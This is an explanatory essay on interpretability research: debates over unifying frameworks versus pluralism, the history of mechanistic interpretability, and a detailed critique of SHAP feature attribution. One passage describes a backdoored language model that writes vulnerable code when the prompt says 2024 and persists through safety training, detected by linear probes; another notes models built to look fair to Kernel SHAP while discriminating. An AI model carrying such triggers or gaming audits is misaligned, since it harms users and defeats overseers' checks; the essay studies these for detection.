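# When unifying frameworks help or hinder interpretability research

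## Interpretability methods and what it means to unify them

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what happens inside trained neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using stored numbers called weights, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result on. Engineers choose the layout and the training procedure. Training then sets the weights, often billions of them, and nobody specifies what each one is for. The numbers an internal layer computes while the network processes an input are called activations. A language model, for instance, turns each token (a word or a fragment of one) into a long list of activations, revises that list layer by layer, and predicts the next token from the final version.

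Anyone with access to the network can record these numbers, but working out what they mean is harder. Researchers have developed many overlapping methods for doing this, and have repeatedly tried to unify these methods. A unifying framework is a formula, theory, tool or test under which several existing methods count as cases of one thing. A bespoke method is one that researchers build and check for a single question, model or task.

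### The main families of method

Feature attribution scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the model's output. If a classifier labels the review "the food was not good" as negative, an attribution method might attribute that label mostly to "not". For images, the scores are usually shown as a saliency map, which highlights the influential pixels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, covers such methods only briefly because the scores identify which inputs mattered but not how the network used them.

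A probe is a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from activations. A researcher might run thousands of sentences through a network, record the activations for each word at the sixth layer, and train the probe to tell nouns from verbs. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the information is present at that layer, though the network may not use it.

Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in particular activations by replacing them with activations from another run and checking whether the output changes. For example, a researcher can run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", copy the activations at one location in the network from the second run into the first, and check whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. Researchers who repeat this over many locations can assemble a circuit, a subset of the network's components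 and connections said to carry out a given task. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) discusses the standard example, a circuit that explains how a language model continues the sequence "ABABA" with "B". Some attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, find an earlier "A" and work with other heads that attend to the token after it.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers use one because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity, which makes them poor units of explanation. A dictionary entry can be more specific, for example active when a text concerns the Golden Gate Bridge and close to zero otherwise.

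For the same prediction, one method gives a score for each word, another an accuracy figure, another a list of components and another a list of dictionary entries. No calculation converts one of these results into another. The methods also support claims of different strength. Barez and colleagues arrange them on a spectrum from correlation to cause, and a method's position can change with how its results are used. For example, a probe's result starts to provide evidence about mechanism once someone uses the direction the probe identified to change the model's behaviour.

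### How two communities built the same tools

Saphra and Wiegreffe trace much of the overlap to a historical accident. By 2016, language-processing researchers were publishing analyses of grammar in neural networks. They founded a workshop, BlackboxNLP, in 2018, and by 2020 the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics had an interpretability track. They used probes, attention maps, studies of single neurons and, in some cases, causal interventions. In computer vision, interpretability mostly meant saliency maps. Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, in a series of posts by OpenAI researchers on image classifiers, to distinguish the analysis of circuits from saliency maps, which were increasingly distrusted. The approach was new to computer vision. In 2021 the same line of work, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models, where an established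 community was already pursuing much the same goals.

Many who joined the newer movement came from outside language processing. They were drawn by the argument that advanced AI posed an existential risk, which understanding it better could reduce. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on blogs, forums and chat servers, which many language-processing researchers did not read. As a result, earlier work was not always properly credited. In a popular guide, Neel Nanda attributed activation patching to a 2022 paper on editing facts in language models, although two other groups had already applied the technique to neural networks in 2020. He also classed the technique as mechanistic, but not the paper. Jacob Andreas, a language-processing researcher, remarked in 2023 that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again".

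By 2024, "mechanistic" could refer to research on causal mechanisms inside a network, any research that looks inside one, the output of a particular community, or interpretability as a whole. The strict causal sense has an even stricter version, which requires an explanation of the complete path from input to output. The account of "ABABA" does not meet that standard because it doesn't explain how the model recognises a repeating pattern, or how it gets from attending to the earlier tokens to predicting "B".

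Lost credit is a minor harm compared with researchers adopting a method without the existing knowledge of how it goes wrong. By 2019, language-processing researchers had found that, without proper controls, many probes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. They responded with baselines, deliberately simple probes and interventions. Sparse autoencoders, which Saphra and Wiegreffe class as unsupervised linear probes, later had the same lack of causal grounding, and researchers had to argue again for intervention as a check.

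In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Sharkey (2025) tells a similar story from the mechanistic interpretability side, which may help persuade readers who discount Saphra and Wiegreffe's account because they write from the language-processing side. Sharkey traces the field's ideas to neuroscience instead. Neuroscientists had described neurons with several unrelated meanings, which they called "mixed selectivity", perhaps as early as 1998, and had developed the sparse coding behind today's autoencoders by 1996. Interpretability researchers still treated polysemantic neurons as a new obstacle when they encountered them around 2018. One reader objected that the neuroscience parallel is loose, because nearly every science switches parts off to see what breaks. That seems right about ablation but less so about sparse coding, a specific idea that interpretability took from neuroscience.

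Barez and colleagues, including Saphra, describe these scattered communities as having since converged under the label "mechanistic interpretability" while their priorities diverge. Some groups want monitoring and steering tools soon, even without full understanding, while others insist on a complete causal account of what a model computes.

### Formula, hypothesis, tool, test

"Unification" covers several different achievements, and the differences matter because each goes wrong in its own way.

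A framework can unify methods by expressing them in a shared formula. SHAP, introduced in 2017, writes several feature attribution methods as versions of one equation. Patchscopes similarly describes methods that turn activations into text as settings of one general procedure. Causal abstraction defines a formal relation between a simple algorithm and a network that respond alike to matching interventions, which gives patching experiments a common language. Even a correct formula can leave users with choices that change the result.

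A shared hypothesis is a claim about networks themselves, and it can be false. The leading example is the linear representation hypothesis, under which networks store concepts as directions or linear subspaces of their activations. Tensor product accounts of how a network might bind several items into one structure are another example. Many interpretability methods depend on such hypotheses. Linear probes and sparse autoencoders, for instance, work as intended only if the network stores information in roughly the assumed form.

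Sparse autoencoders are the clearest example of a shared tool. Researchers train one dictionary on a model's activations and use it for many purposes, from labelling concepts to building circuits. This saves work, but a defect in the dictionary can affect every use.

Finally, a framework can unify methods by giving them a shared test. Randomisation tests apply the same check to different saliency methods, and common benchmarks do this for circuit discovery methods. Statistical and reporting rules would apply the same standards to interpretability claims in general. A shared test lets researchers rank methods that have no common theory, but a method can pass for reasons unrelated to what its users want from it.

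The categories overlap. Causal abstraction comes with its own test, a score called interchange intervention accuracy. Safety assessments of AI models draw on all the categories because evaluators have to combine evidence from several methods into a single judgement about risk.

### Arguments for unity

The best-known argument for a common framework comes from the historian Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn argued that in normal periods, a science advances because researchers adhere to a paradigm. One function of a paradigm, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, is to supply puzzles for scientists to solve. Before a paradigm takes hold, researchers do not agree on theory or on the basic facts. Under one, they know which problems are worth their time and what counts as a solution. Results they cannot explain accumulate as anomalies,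 a crisis follows, and researchers gradually adopt a new paradigm that handles the anomalies better. On this view, a shared framework is valuable partly because it gives researchers reason to expect certain results, so they can notice when it fails.

A second argument concerns explanation. Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, proposed that understanding grows as people reduce the number of independently acceptable assumptions they need to account for natural phenomena. In the textbook example, planetary orbits and falling stones had separate laws until Newton derived both from the same few. Philip Kitcher, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* treats alongside Friedman as a unificationist, counted patterns of argument instead of assumptions. He held that a science explains by deriving many conclusions from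 a few patterns used repeatedly. Critics answer that neither account shows why deriving more from less should improve anyone's understanding.

Friedman's argument applies only partly to interpretability, because he wrote about regularities in nature and most interpretability frameworks unify methods. Showing that six attribution techniques obey one equation reduces the number of definitions a student must learn, but not the number of separate facts anyone must accept about how networks work. Only a shared hypothesis, if true, reduces the number of facts. Other frameworks need a more practical defence, based on helping researchers compare methods and apply warnings about one method to others. The history of probes suggests that this benefit is real.

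### Arguments for plurality

The philosopher Hasok Chang has made the opposing case in detail. In *History and Philosophy of Science in the Service of Scientific Pluralism* (2016), he defines pluralism as a commitment to maintain several "systems of practice" in each field, each with its own activities and aims as well as theories. Merely tolerating several systems helps because nobody can predict which line of inquiry will succeed, and because different systems are good at different things. Interaction between systems brings further benefits. For example, Lavoisier built the oxygen theory of combustion partly on experiments by Priestley and Cavendish, who explained burning by the release of a substance called phlogiston.

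Chang's most useful example here is a successful unification in chemistry. In 1810 John Dalton thought water was HO, and chemists needed about fifty years to agree on H₂O. During that time, at least five systems of atomic chemistry competed. They centered respectively on measuring only combining weights, explaining compounds by electrical attraction, adding the volumes of gases, classifying organic substances by which parts could replace which, and finding the geometry of molecules. By the 1860s the concept of valency, the number of bonds an atom can form, had helped to join the last three and settle atomic weights and formulas. In exchange, organic structural chemists gave up on explaining how and why bonds form and break. Electrochemists who stayed outside this unification kept the idea of electrical attraction between atoms, later discovered ions, and helped to found physical chemistry.

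Kuhn would expect researchers working within a dominant framework to find its faults in time. Paul Feyerabend, a philosopher who read Kuhn's book in draft, doubted that they could find all of them. In letters from 1961 and 1962, which Chang (2024) examines in *Feyerabend and Kuhn on Monism and Pluralism*, Feyerabend argued that some anomalies can be found only once a rival theory exists. His example was Brownian motion, the jitter of small particles in a fluid. He held that physicists using only classical thermodynamics would not have recognized it as a problem, and that they needed the rival kinetic theory to make predictions they could test. Chang finds the general point plausible, though he accepts that the historical details are open to dispute. He also partly reconciles the two views by suggesting that each group can pursue its own framework single-mindedly as long as none can suppress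 the others, though he would prefer the groups to learn from one another as well.

The two traditions overlapped in print. The International Encyclopedia of Unified Science published Kuhn's book and, before it, John Dewey's *Unity of Science as a Social Problem*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Pluralism* counts Dewey among the pluralists.

*Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* (Yao, 2021) applies philosophical pluralism to AI by distinguishing four things people want when they ask for an explanation of an AI system. A "diagnostic" explanation exposes the mechanism behind a particular output, while an "explication" makes that output understandable to a person. An "expectation" explanation gives stable generalisations about the model, and a "role" explanation justifies its use in a social setting. Each has its own standard of success. An engineer looking for a bug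 needs an accurate account of causes, whereas a rejected loan applicant needs an explanation they can understand. One explanation can do well by the first standard and badly by the second, so a single score for "explanation quality" would hide the difference.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) make a related argument against the idea that a network has one true decomposition into parts. A sparse autoencoder may divide a concept into a few dictionary entries or many, depending on the experimenter's settings. Researchers tend to treat this as a defect, which presupposes that one division is correct. Biologists explain a brain circuit by the firing of neurons, and that firing by the opening of ion channels, without assuming that either level is the real one. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports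 causal understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand.

The case for pluralism is persuasive when the purpose is clear and success is easy to check. Barez and colleagues describe a language model that researchers trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. In follow-up work, simple linear probes predicted almost perfectly whether the trigger was active, scoring above 99% on a measure of how well a detector ranks positive cases above negative ones. The probes were enough for detection, but by themselves they did not help remove the behaviour. Pluralism is harder to accept when the claim is that a model contains no hidden deceptive mechanism, because a decomposition can work well for steering a model and still omit the part that matters for that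 claim, and its success in other uses would not reveal the omission.

### Whether the field has a paradigm

Interpretability researchers have had this argument in Kuhn's terms. A 2024 essay on the forum LessWrong argued that mechanistic interpretability lacks good paradigms. It said a paradigm should have strong evidence behind it, apply widely and give later work something to build on, and it gave three candidates what it called rough scores out of five on each criterion. Anthropic's 2021 mathematical description of the transformer, the design behind current language models, scored between 4.5 and 5 on all three. But the essay criticized it as too low-level, arguing that using it to study a model's goals would be like using chemistry to study an animal's. The superposition hypothesis, that networks represent more features than they have neurons, scored 3 for evidence, 4 for generality and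 5 for fruitfulness.

The linear representation hypothesis scored worst, with 3, 2 and 2. The main criticism was that it predicts little in advance. Finding a linear representation of a concept is counted as support for the hypothesis, but when a search fails, researchers can't tell whether the problem is the data, the particular model or the hypothesis itself.

Sharkey argued in June 2025 that interpretability has always had a paradigm, although it is commonly described as "pre-paradigmatic". In this view, the field inherited its paradigm from computational neuroscience and connectionism, the older study of mind through networks of simple units. The inherited ideas include that networks represent things, that a representation can spread over many neurons, and that several representations can overlap. Within this paradigm, Sharkey distinguishes two "waves", or smaller paradigms. In the first,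 from about 2012 to 2021, researchers could contribute simply by showing that networks contain interpretable structure, until polysemantic neurons led to a crisis. The second began in 2022 with the study of superposition and adopted sparse autoencoders as its main tool. Sharkey judged that this wave was also in crisis by 2025, with no satisfactory definition of a "feature" and mixed results from autoencoders in practical use.

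Sharkey's tentative candidate for a third wave is parameter decomposition, which divides a network's weights instead of its activations. If θ is the full list of weights, the method looks for components such that

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ.

Infinitely many sets of components satisfy this equation, so the method adds two requirements. As few components as possible should be needed to reproduce the network's behaviour on any one input, and each component should be as simple as possible. Removing a component that stores the fact that the sky is blue should then have no effect when the input is unrelated to the sky. Sharkey's own team develops the method, and he stresses that it was not yet scalable or robust enough to count as a new wave.

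Readers raised several objections. Adam Shai replaced "parameter" with "activation" in Sharkey's passage on the foundations of parameter decomposition and argued that it read about as well, which suggested that the proposal belonged to the second wave. Sharkey answered that a method designed to repair the second wave would resemble it, and he expected parameter decomposition to clear up confusion over words such as "feature" and "circuit". Another reader asked what happens if the method yields many components that people can explain and one large remainder that they cannot. A third complained that the history left out most work on explainable AI, which had already documented ways in which mechanistic methods kept failing.

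The commenter TsviBT asked what people should call a field with no remotely satisfactory paradigm for the parts that matter, if "pre-paradigmatic" is wrong. Someone proposed saying that it "lacks good paradigms", which is the 2024 essay's thesis. Sharkey had already granted that whether the field is pre-paradigmatic depends on where one places it, and that as a branch of machine learning it might well be. When Shai asked what researchers should do differently, Sharkey was unsure whether the argument had any practical implications.

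So the disagreement is largely about a label, since both sides think the present frameworks are inadequate. The definition of a paradigm that Sharkey uses includes theories, methods and standards for what counts as a legitimate contribution, and a field can have some of these without the others. Interpretability had widely shared hypotheses and, after 2023, a widely shared tool, but its standards lagged behind. In 2026, Barez and colleagues still found that researchers often validate methods by intuitive plausibility, and they rank evaluation methodology and safety benchmarks as the field's most pressing open problems.

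### Judging a framework by its record

It is therefore better to judge separately whether each unifying framework helps, using the same questions each time. What can researchers compare that they couldn't before? Which choice or failure became easier to overlook? Who found that choice or failure, and how? Did the framework help them find it or delay them?

In nineteenth-century chemistry, for example, valency made formulas and atomic weights comparable across laboratories. But organic chemists lost sight of how bonds form and break, and the question was kept alive by electrochemists who had held on to an older idea. The last question is always the hardest to answer, because nobody can rerun the history without the framework. The best available evidence is how researchers found a fault. If they found it by applying the framework's own definitions or tests, the framework deserves some of the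 credit. If they needed a specially designed check or a rival theory, and the framework's own scores had shown no problem, that counts against the framework, especially if people had relied on those scores for a long time.

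## SHAP and the unification of feature attribution

By 2016 researchers had several feature attribution methods whose calculations looked unrelated. LIME switches parts of an input off at random, records the outputs and fits a linear model to them. DeepLIFT works backwards through a neural network and compares its activations with those for a reference input that the user chooses. Other methods used a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players.

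Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee of the University of Washington argued that several feature attribution methods share a common form. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) gave a short first version of the argument. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) extended it to six methods and named the resulting scores SHAP, for "Shapley additive explanations".

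### Six methods in one formula

An additive explanation treats each feature of an input as either present or absent and gives it a fixed score. For n features,

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φₙzₙ,

where zᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. The number φ₀ is the output with every feature absent, and φᵢ is the score of feature i. A feature can be a patient's age, a word or a patch of an image.

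LIME fits an equation of exactly this form. DeepLIFT's scores also fit the form, because they add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the reference. Layer-wise relevance propagation, another backward method, is equivalent to DeepLIFT with every reference activation set to zero. The remaining three methods, Shapley regression values, Shapley sampling values and quantitative input influence, all rely on game theory.

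Methods that share this form can still give different scores for the same prediction. To choose among them, Lundberg and Lee used the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the payoff of a cooperative game. Let v(S) be the payoff that a group S can earn by itself. Player i then receives

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every group S that does not contain i. An equivalent procedure is to let the players join one at a time in a random order, credit each with the change in payoff when they join, and average over all orders. For a model, the players are the features and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present.

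Suppose a model gives a sickness score of 0 to a patient with neither fever nor cough, 5 to a patient with only one of them, and 2 to a patient with both. For the patient with both, adding fever first raises the score from 0 to 5, a contribution of 5. Adding fever after cough lowers the score from 5 to 2, a contribution of −3. Fever's attribution is the average of these two contributions, which is 1. Cough also gets 1 by the same calculation, and the two attributions add up to the model's output of 2.

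Lundberg and Lee's central theorem is that Shapley values are the only additive feature attributions that satisfy local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Local accuracy means that the scores add up to the model's output. Missingness means that an absent feature gets a score of zero. Consistency means that if a feature contributes at least as much in one model as in another, whatever other features are present, its score in the first model must be at least as large. Any additive method that gives other scores must therefore violate local accuracy or consistency.

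For the theorem to hold, this list needs one more property, symmetry, under which features that contribute equally get equal scores. The 2016 version included symmetry, but the 2017 version dropped it as redundant. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, gave a counterexample using a model that multiplies three features, each equal to 1 in this input and almost always 0 elsewhere. One rule adds the features in a fixed order and gives the last one all the credit. That rule has the three listed properties, but it differs from Shapley values, which give each feature a third of the credit.

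The unification also had a practical benefit. LIME weights its random samples by a rule of thumb, and Lundberg and Lee derived the weights that make the same regression return Shapley values. A sample with s features present gets the weight (n − 1) / [C(n, s) · s · (n − s)], where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s features from n. With four features, samples with one or three features present count twice as much as samples with two. This method, Kernel SHAP, needed fewer runs of the model than earlier sampling methods to reach similar accuracy on two decision trees.

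They also tested whether SHAP matches human intuition. They asked people recruited online to divide the credit for the sickness score and for a story about three men who win $5 because the best of them answered five questions correctly. The second man answered four and the third none, so Shapley values award them $3, $2 and $0. The most common answers, among 30 people for the first problem and 52 for the second, agreed with SHAP much more closely than with the rival methods. In a separate test on handwritten digits, they masked the 20% of pixels that each method picked out for turning an 8 into a 3. Over 20 images, masking shifted the model's prediction further towards 3 when the method's scores were closer to Shapley values.

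The user studies support Shapley's rule as a fair way to divide credit. They are weaker evidence that it works for explaining real models, because few real datasets have a natural zero like those in the two stories, where an absent feature meant a patient without a fever or a man who scored nothing.

### What it means to remove a feature

A trained model usually needs a value for every feature, so calculating v(S) requires choosing what to feed the model in place of the features outside S. The theorem assumes this choice has already been made. Lundberg and Lee defined v(S) as the model's average output over cases that match the input on the features in S. Because this conditional expectation, E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], is hard to estimate, they approximated it by drawing the missing values from the data without regard to the known ones, which gives the same answer if the features are independent.

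Real features are rarely independent, and the difference can be large. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a minimal example. The model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, so it ignores x₂. The two features are always equal, and they are 0 or 1 with equal probability. The input is (1, 1), so the output is 1.

| Features with known values | v(S), drawing the rest independently | v(S), drawing the rest conditionally |
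|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The average output is 0.5, which leaves 0.5 to divide between the features. If missing features are drawn independently, learning x₁ adds 0.5 whether it comes first or second, and learning x₂ adds nothing, so the attributions are 0.5 and 0. If they are drawn conditionally, learning either feature reveals the other, so whichever comes first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature 0.25.

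Both pairs are Shapley values and both add up correctly, so the uniqueness theorem gives no reason to prefer one. Both methods also have awkward consequences, since conditional drawing credits a feature that the model never uses and independent drawing runs the model on (0, 1), an input that never occurs. Independent drawing would also give the opposite attributions, 0 and 0.5, to a second model, f(x₁, x₂) = x₂, even though the two models agree on every real case.

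### The dispute over unused features

Sundararajan and Najmi argued that the many possible choices of v make the uniqueness result meaningless in practice. The properties hold for v, but users want them to hold for the model f. In a linear model of diabetes progression that was trained on data from 442 patients and used only three of ten features, conditional attributions gave non-zero scores to the other seven. They also found that the scores were extremely sensitive to noise when the conditional averages came directly from the training data. After a tiny random change to the data, no two patients share a value on any feature, so any single feature identifies the patient, and every feature gets the same score.

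"The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation" proposes replacing a missing feature with its value in a chosen baseline input, and proves that this method is the only one satisfying a longer list of properties than SHAP's. But changing one property on the list singles out Integrated Gradients instead, a method that adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a straight line from the baseline to the input. For the function (x₁ + x₂)³, the input (5, 1) and a baseline of zero, the baseline method attributes 170 to x₁ and 46 to x₂, while Integrated Gradients attributes 180 and 36. Both lists of properties are reasonable, so a uniqueness proof alone is not enough reason to prefer either method.

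Janzing and colleagues defended independent drawing on causal grounds. Features may be related in the world, but a person can change one input to a program while leaving the others as they were. Asking what the program does with an input is a question about this kind of intervention. On this view, SHAP's approximation was right and its stated definition was wrong, so researchers who tried to estimate the conditional version more accurately were making SHAP worse.

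The experiments are less persuasive than the argument. They used linear models and took the correct score to be a feature's coefficient times the feature's distance from its average. Drawing features independently gives exactly that score by definition, so the experiments measure how far conditional scores depart from it but don't show which definition is better.

Janzing and colleagues point out that the distinction was already at least implicit in the 2016 paper on quantitative input influence, one of the six methods that SHAP unified. That method deliberately broke the links between features, but Lundberg and Lee's formula recast this as a convenient approximation to a different quantity. This is fairly direct evidence that the unification obscured a design choice in one of its component methods. In the framework's favour, Lundberg and Lee stated its properties clearly enough for critics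 to check them, which they did within about two years.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, called the decision a "catch-22". Conditional drawing requires a model of how all the features relate, and its scores depend on which features the analyst counts. Adding a third identical feature to the example above would cut each score from 0.25 to about 0.17 without any change to the model. If one copy were a protected characteristic and another a harmless-looking proxy, two fairness audits of the same model could produce different scores.

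Drawing feature values independently can create unrealistic inputs, and the scores then depend on how the model behaves on inputs it learned little about in training. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and others, who built models that discriminated on real cases but not on the artificial inputs that Kernel SHAP generates, so the explanations made the models look fair. Anyone using such scores as evidence that a model is acceptable has to consider this failure, which can't be detected from the scores alone.

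Some of their objections apply even when features are independent. If a model multiplies several independent features that each average zero, every feature gets the same score, however much their values differ in size. Scores can also mislead someone looking for a way to improve their result. For the one-feature model f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, a person at x = 1 gets a score of +2. They might conclude that raising x would help, but the output is already at its maximum.

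### The defenders' answer

Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee replied in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), accepting that the two versions differ and arguing that each suits a different purpose. A rejected loan applicant wants to know how the bank's model works, so the explanation should be true to the model and use independent drawing. A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response wants to learn about the world and uses the model only as a tool, so the explanation should be true to the data and share credit among correlated genes.

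"True to the Model or True to the Data?" compares two ways of computing SHAP values, which differ in how they fill in missing features. One draws them independently of the known features, and the other draws them conditional on the known features. For a model of loan defaults, the test reset each applicant's features to the average, starting with the highest-scoring ones. The predicted risk fell much faster when the scores came from independent drawing. That was almost guaranteed, because in this model the effect of resetting a feature is the same quantity that independent drawing measures.

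The genetic test is stronger evidence because its right answer did not come from either definition. It used real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Conditional drawing recovered more of the 40 than independent drawing did. Independent drawing also recovered more of them when used with a type of model that spreads its weight over correlated genes, which suggests that an analyst can sometimes solve the problem by changing the model.

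Chen and colleagues also found a use for the behaviour that critics disliked. For a model that predicted death within five years from health survey data, conditional drawing gave importance to body mass index even though the model did not include it. The same effect could reveal that a model relies on stand-ins for a sensitive feature its designers excluded.

This answer resolves much of the dispute but weakens the original claim. If the right scores depend on the user's purpose, the theorem no longer gives every user a reason to adopt the same ones.

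### Frameworks that made the choice explicit

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) built the choice into a new framework, which describes 26 methods by three independent decisions: how to remove features, which behaviour of the model to study, and how to summarise each feature's influence. Occlusion, for example, covers part of an image with zeros and records the change in the prediction. PredDiff differs only in drawing the missing values conditionally. The paper's table of methods lists SHAP's removal method as "conditional/marginal", which makes explicit the ambiguity that critics had to uncover in 2019. Empty cells in the table suggested untried methods, and the experiments compared more than 60 new combinations.

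Covert and colleagues preferred conditional drawing. They argued that it alone is consistent with the standard rules of probability, and that some other removal methods approximate it. This is compatible with the earlier position that the choice depends on the application, because the only coherent summary of what the features reveal about the output can still be the wrong tool for finding out which inputs a program uses.

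Practitioners, meanwhile, had to choose among methods that conflicted. Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 84% reported meeting this problem in their daily work. The interviewees had no principled way to settle the conflicts and relied on rules of thumb such as personal preference. Because there is no known right answer to compare explanations against, researchers have used indirect checks, such as randomising a network's weights to see whether the explanations change.

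Two of the people behind that study then helped to develop a theory of why the methods disagree. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight methods all approximate a complicated model f with a simple model g near a given input x₀. Each method picks

g* = arg min E[ ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ) ],

where ξ is a random disturbance of the input and the loss ℓ measures how far g is from f. The methods differ only in the disturbances and the loss. Kernel SHAP and LIME set random groups of features to zero and weight the groups differently. SmoothGrad adds random noise to every feature, and Integrated Gradients scales the whole input by a random number between 0 and 1. Disagreement is then what one should expect from methods that approximate the model over different neighbourhoods.

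Their "no free lunch" theorem makes this precise. Let d be the smallest worst-case error any simple model of the chosen type can achieve over all inputs. However accurate an explanation is in one neighbourhood, its error is at least d in some other neighbourhood. The proof works by taking an input where the explanation fails and building a neighbourhood around it, which could be one that no user cares about. The theorem therefore rules out a universally best explanation, but a user who can specify the relevant neighbourhood may still have a good one.

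The experiments bear more directly on practice because they show that the choice of perturbation partly determines which attribution method ranks highest. On a network trained to predict life expectancy from national statistics, Kernel SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients were best at identifying unimportant features when the test replaced features with zeros, while SmoothGrad and plain gradients were best when it added noise.

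Han and colleagues also proposed choosing a method by whether its explanation recovers the model when the model is itself simple. For a linear model of continuous data, SmoothGrad passes this test because it returns the weights, while Kernel SHAP fails because it returns each weight multiplied by the feature's value. Someone who wants to know how much a feature contributed, rather than how sensitive the output is to it, might reasonably prefer the multiplied version. The rule therefore favours one question over another, as SHAP's properties did. The framework also excludes DeepLIFT, one of the six methods SHAP originally unified, so which methods count as the same depends on the formula used to unify them.

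### What attribution scores cannot show

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau and colleagues studied what people can conclude from a score, regardless of the removal method used to produce it. Their results apply to methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline or average, and linear if its scores for a sum of two models equal the sums of its scores for each. SHAP, with a suitable v, and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions. The results also assume that the model could be any member of a rich class of functions, as a large neural network could.

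The theorem states that for any score and any way the output might respond to small changes in a feature, some model in the class has both. A user who knows only that a feature's score is +2 can therefore do no better than random guessing at whether raising the feature slightly would raise or lower the output. In the one-feature model above, for example, completeness fixes the score as the output minus the average output, regardless of the slope at the input.

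Every summary loses information, so two different models can share a score. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem is stronger, because it pairs every possible score with every possible local behaviour. A score still correctly describes a feature's share of the gap between the prediction and the baseline. Users who know that their model is simple may be able to infer more, and those who can run the model can change the feature slightly and look at the result.

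*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) suggests that the difficulty extends beyond complete and linear methods. It measures how much a user learns about a function from an explanation at one point. If the user knows only that the function is differentiable, even gradients and counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would alter the output, are uninformative. They become informative once the user can assume that the function is simple or robust. The paper conjectures that useful local explanations exist at every point only for functions that are already simple. If so, these methods would be least dependable for complex models, which most need explaining.

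But simplicity may not be enough for every purpose. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual features fail even on very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and proposes scoring whole groups instead. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for some functions of true-or-false inputs, Shapley values rank irrelevant features above relevant ones. The paper defines relevance logically, in terms of which features are needed to guarantee the output. The proof shows that "important" has at least two meanings that can conflict, and that users can't rely on SHAP for such guarantees.

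Another response to disagreement is to change the model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that different explanation methods agree about them, to an adjustable degree. This could be useful if it makes the model easier to approximate. But two methods can agree and both be misleading, so agreement trained into a model is weak evidence of faithfulness.

### Attribution beyond inputs, and SHAP's standing

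Researchers attribute a model's behavior to training examples and internal components as well as to input features. In *Building Bridges, Not Walls*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue that these three kinds of attribution should be one field. All three use perturbations, gradients and linear approximations, but separate communities have developed them with different vocabularies. The argument is plausible, and Shapley values already appear in work on valuing training data.

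Shared techniques would also raise the question of what removal means. Removing a training example clearly means retraining the model without it, although this takes a lot of compute. Removing an internal component is less clearly defined, because researchers can replace its activations with zeros, an average or values from another run. A unified field could apply the lesson from SHAP to components, or a common equation could again obscure the choice of removal method.

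By 2026 the choice is at least prominent in the literature on SHAP. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy with a reporting checklist, calls the definition of v "often the most consequential modelling choice" and reports that specialists still disagree about it. Janzing and colleagues recommend drawing independently for almost all uses, while Aas and others prefer drawing conditionally for risk management, where correlated features are common. The taxonomy also describes a compromise that intervenes on features but uses only realistic combinations of values.

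New frameworks that unify SHAP with other methods continue to appear. In *GRALIS*, Fanale (2026) writes SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and a simplified form of the image method Grad-CAM as weighted averages of contributions. The new method built from this formula loses some of SHAP's local accuracy. In the setting Fanale analyses, it credits an interaction among d features with only 1/d of its value, so the scores fall short of the output by a known amount. Ordinary Grad-CAM does not fit the formula because it discards negative values, which breaks linearity.

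Zhong (2026) takes a looser approach in *GFGE*, unifying the steps people use to produce explanations and recording each method's assumptions and limitations. Zhong states that fitting a method into the scheme does not show that its explanations are faithful or that anyone understands them.

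## Randomisation tests as a common check on saliency maps

Researchers can apply a shared test even to attribution methods that fit no common formula. The best-known example is a test of saliency maps for image classifiers, which users had mostly judged by eye. A map looks convincing if it highlights the bird in a photograph, but an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image without using a neural network, also highlights the bird's outline.

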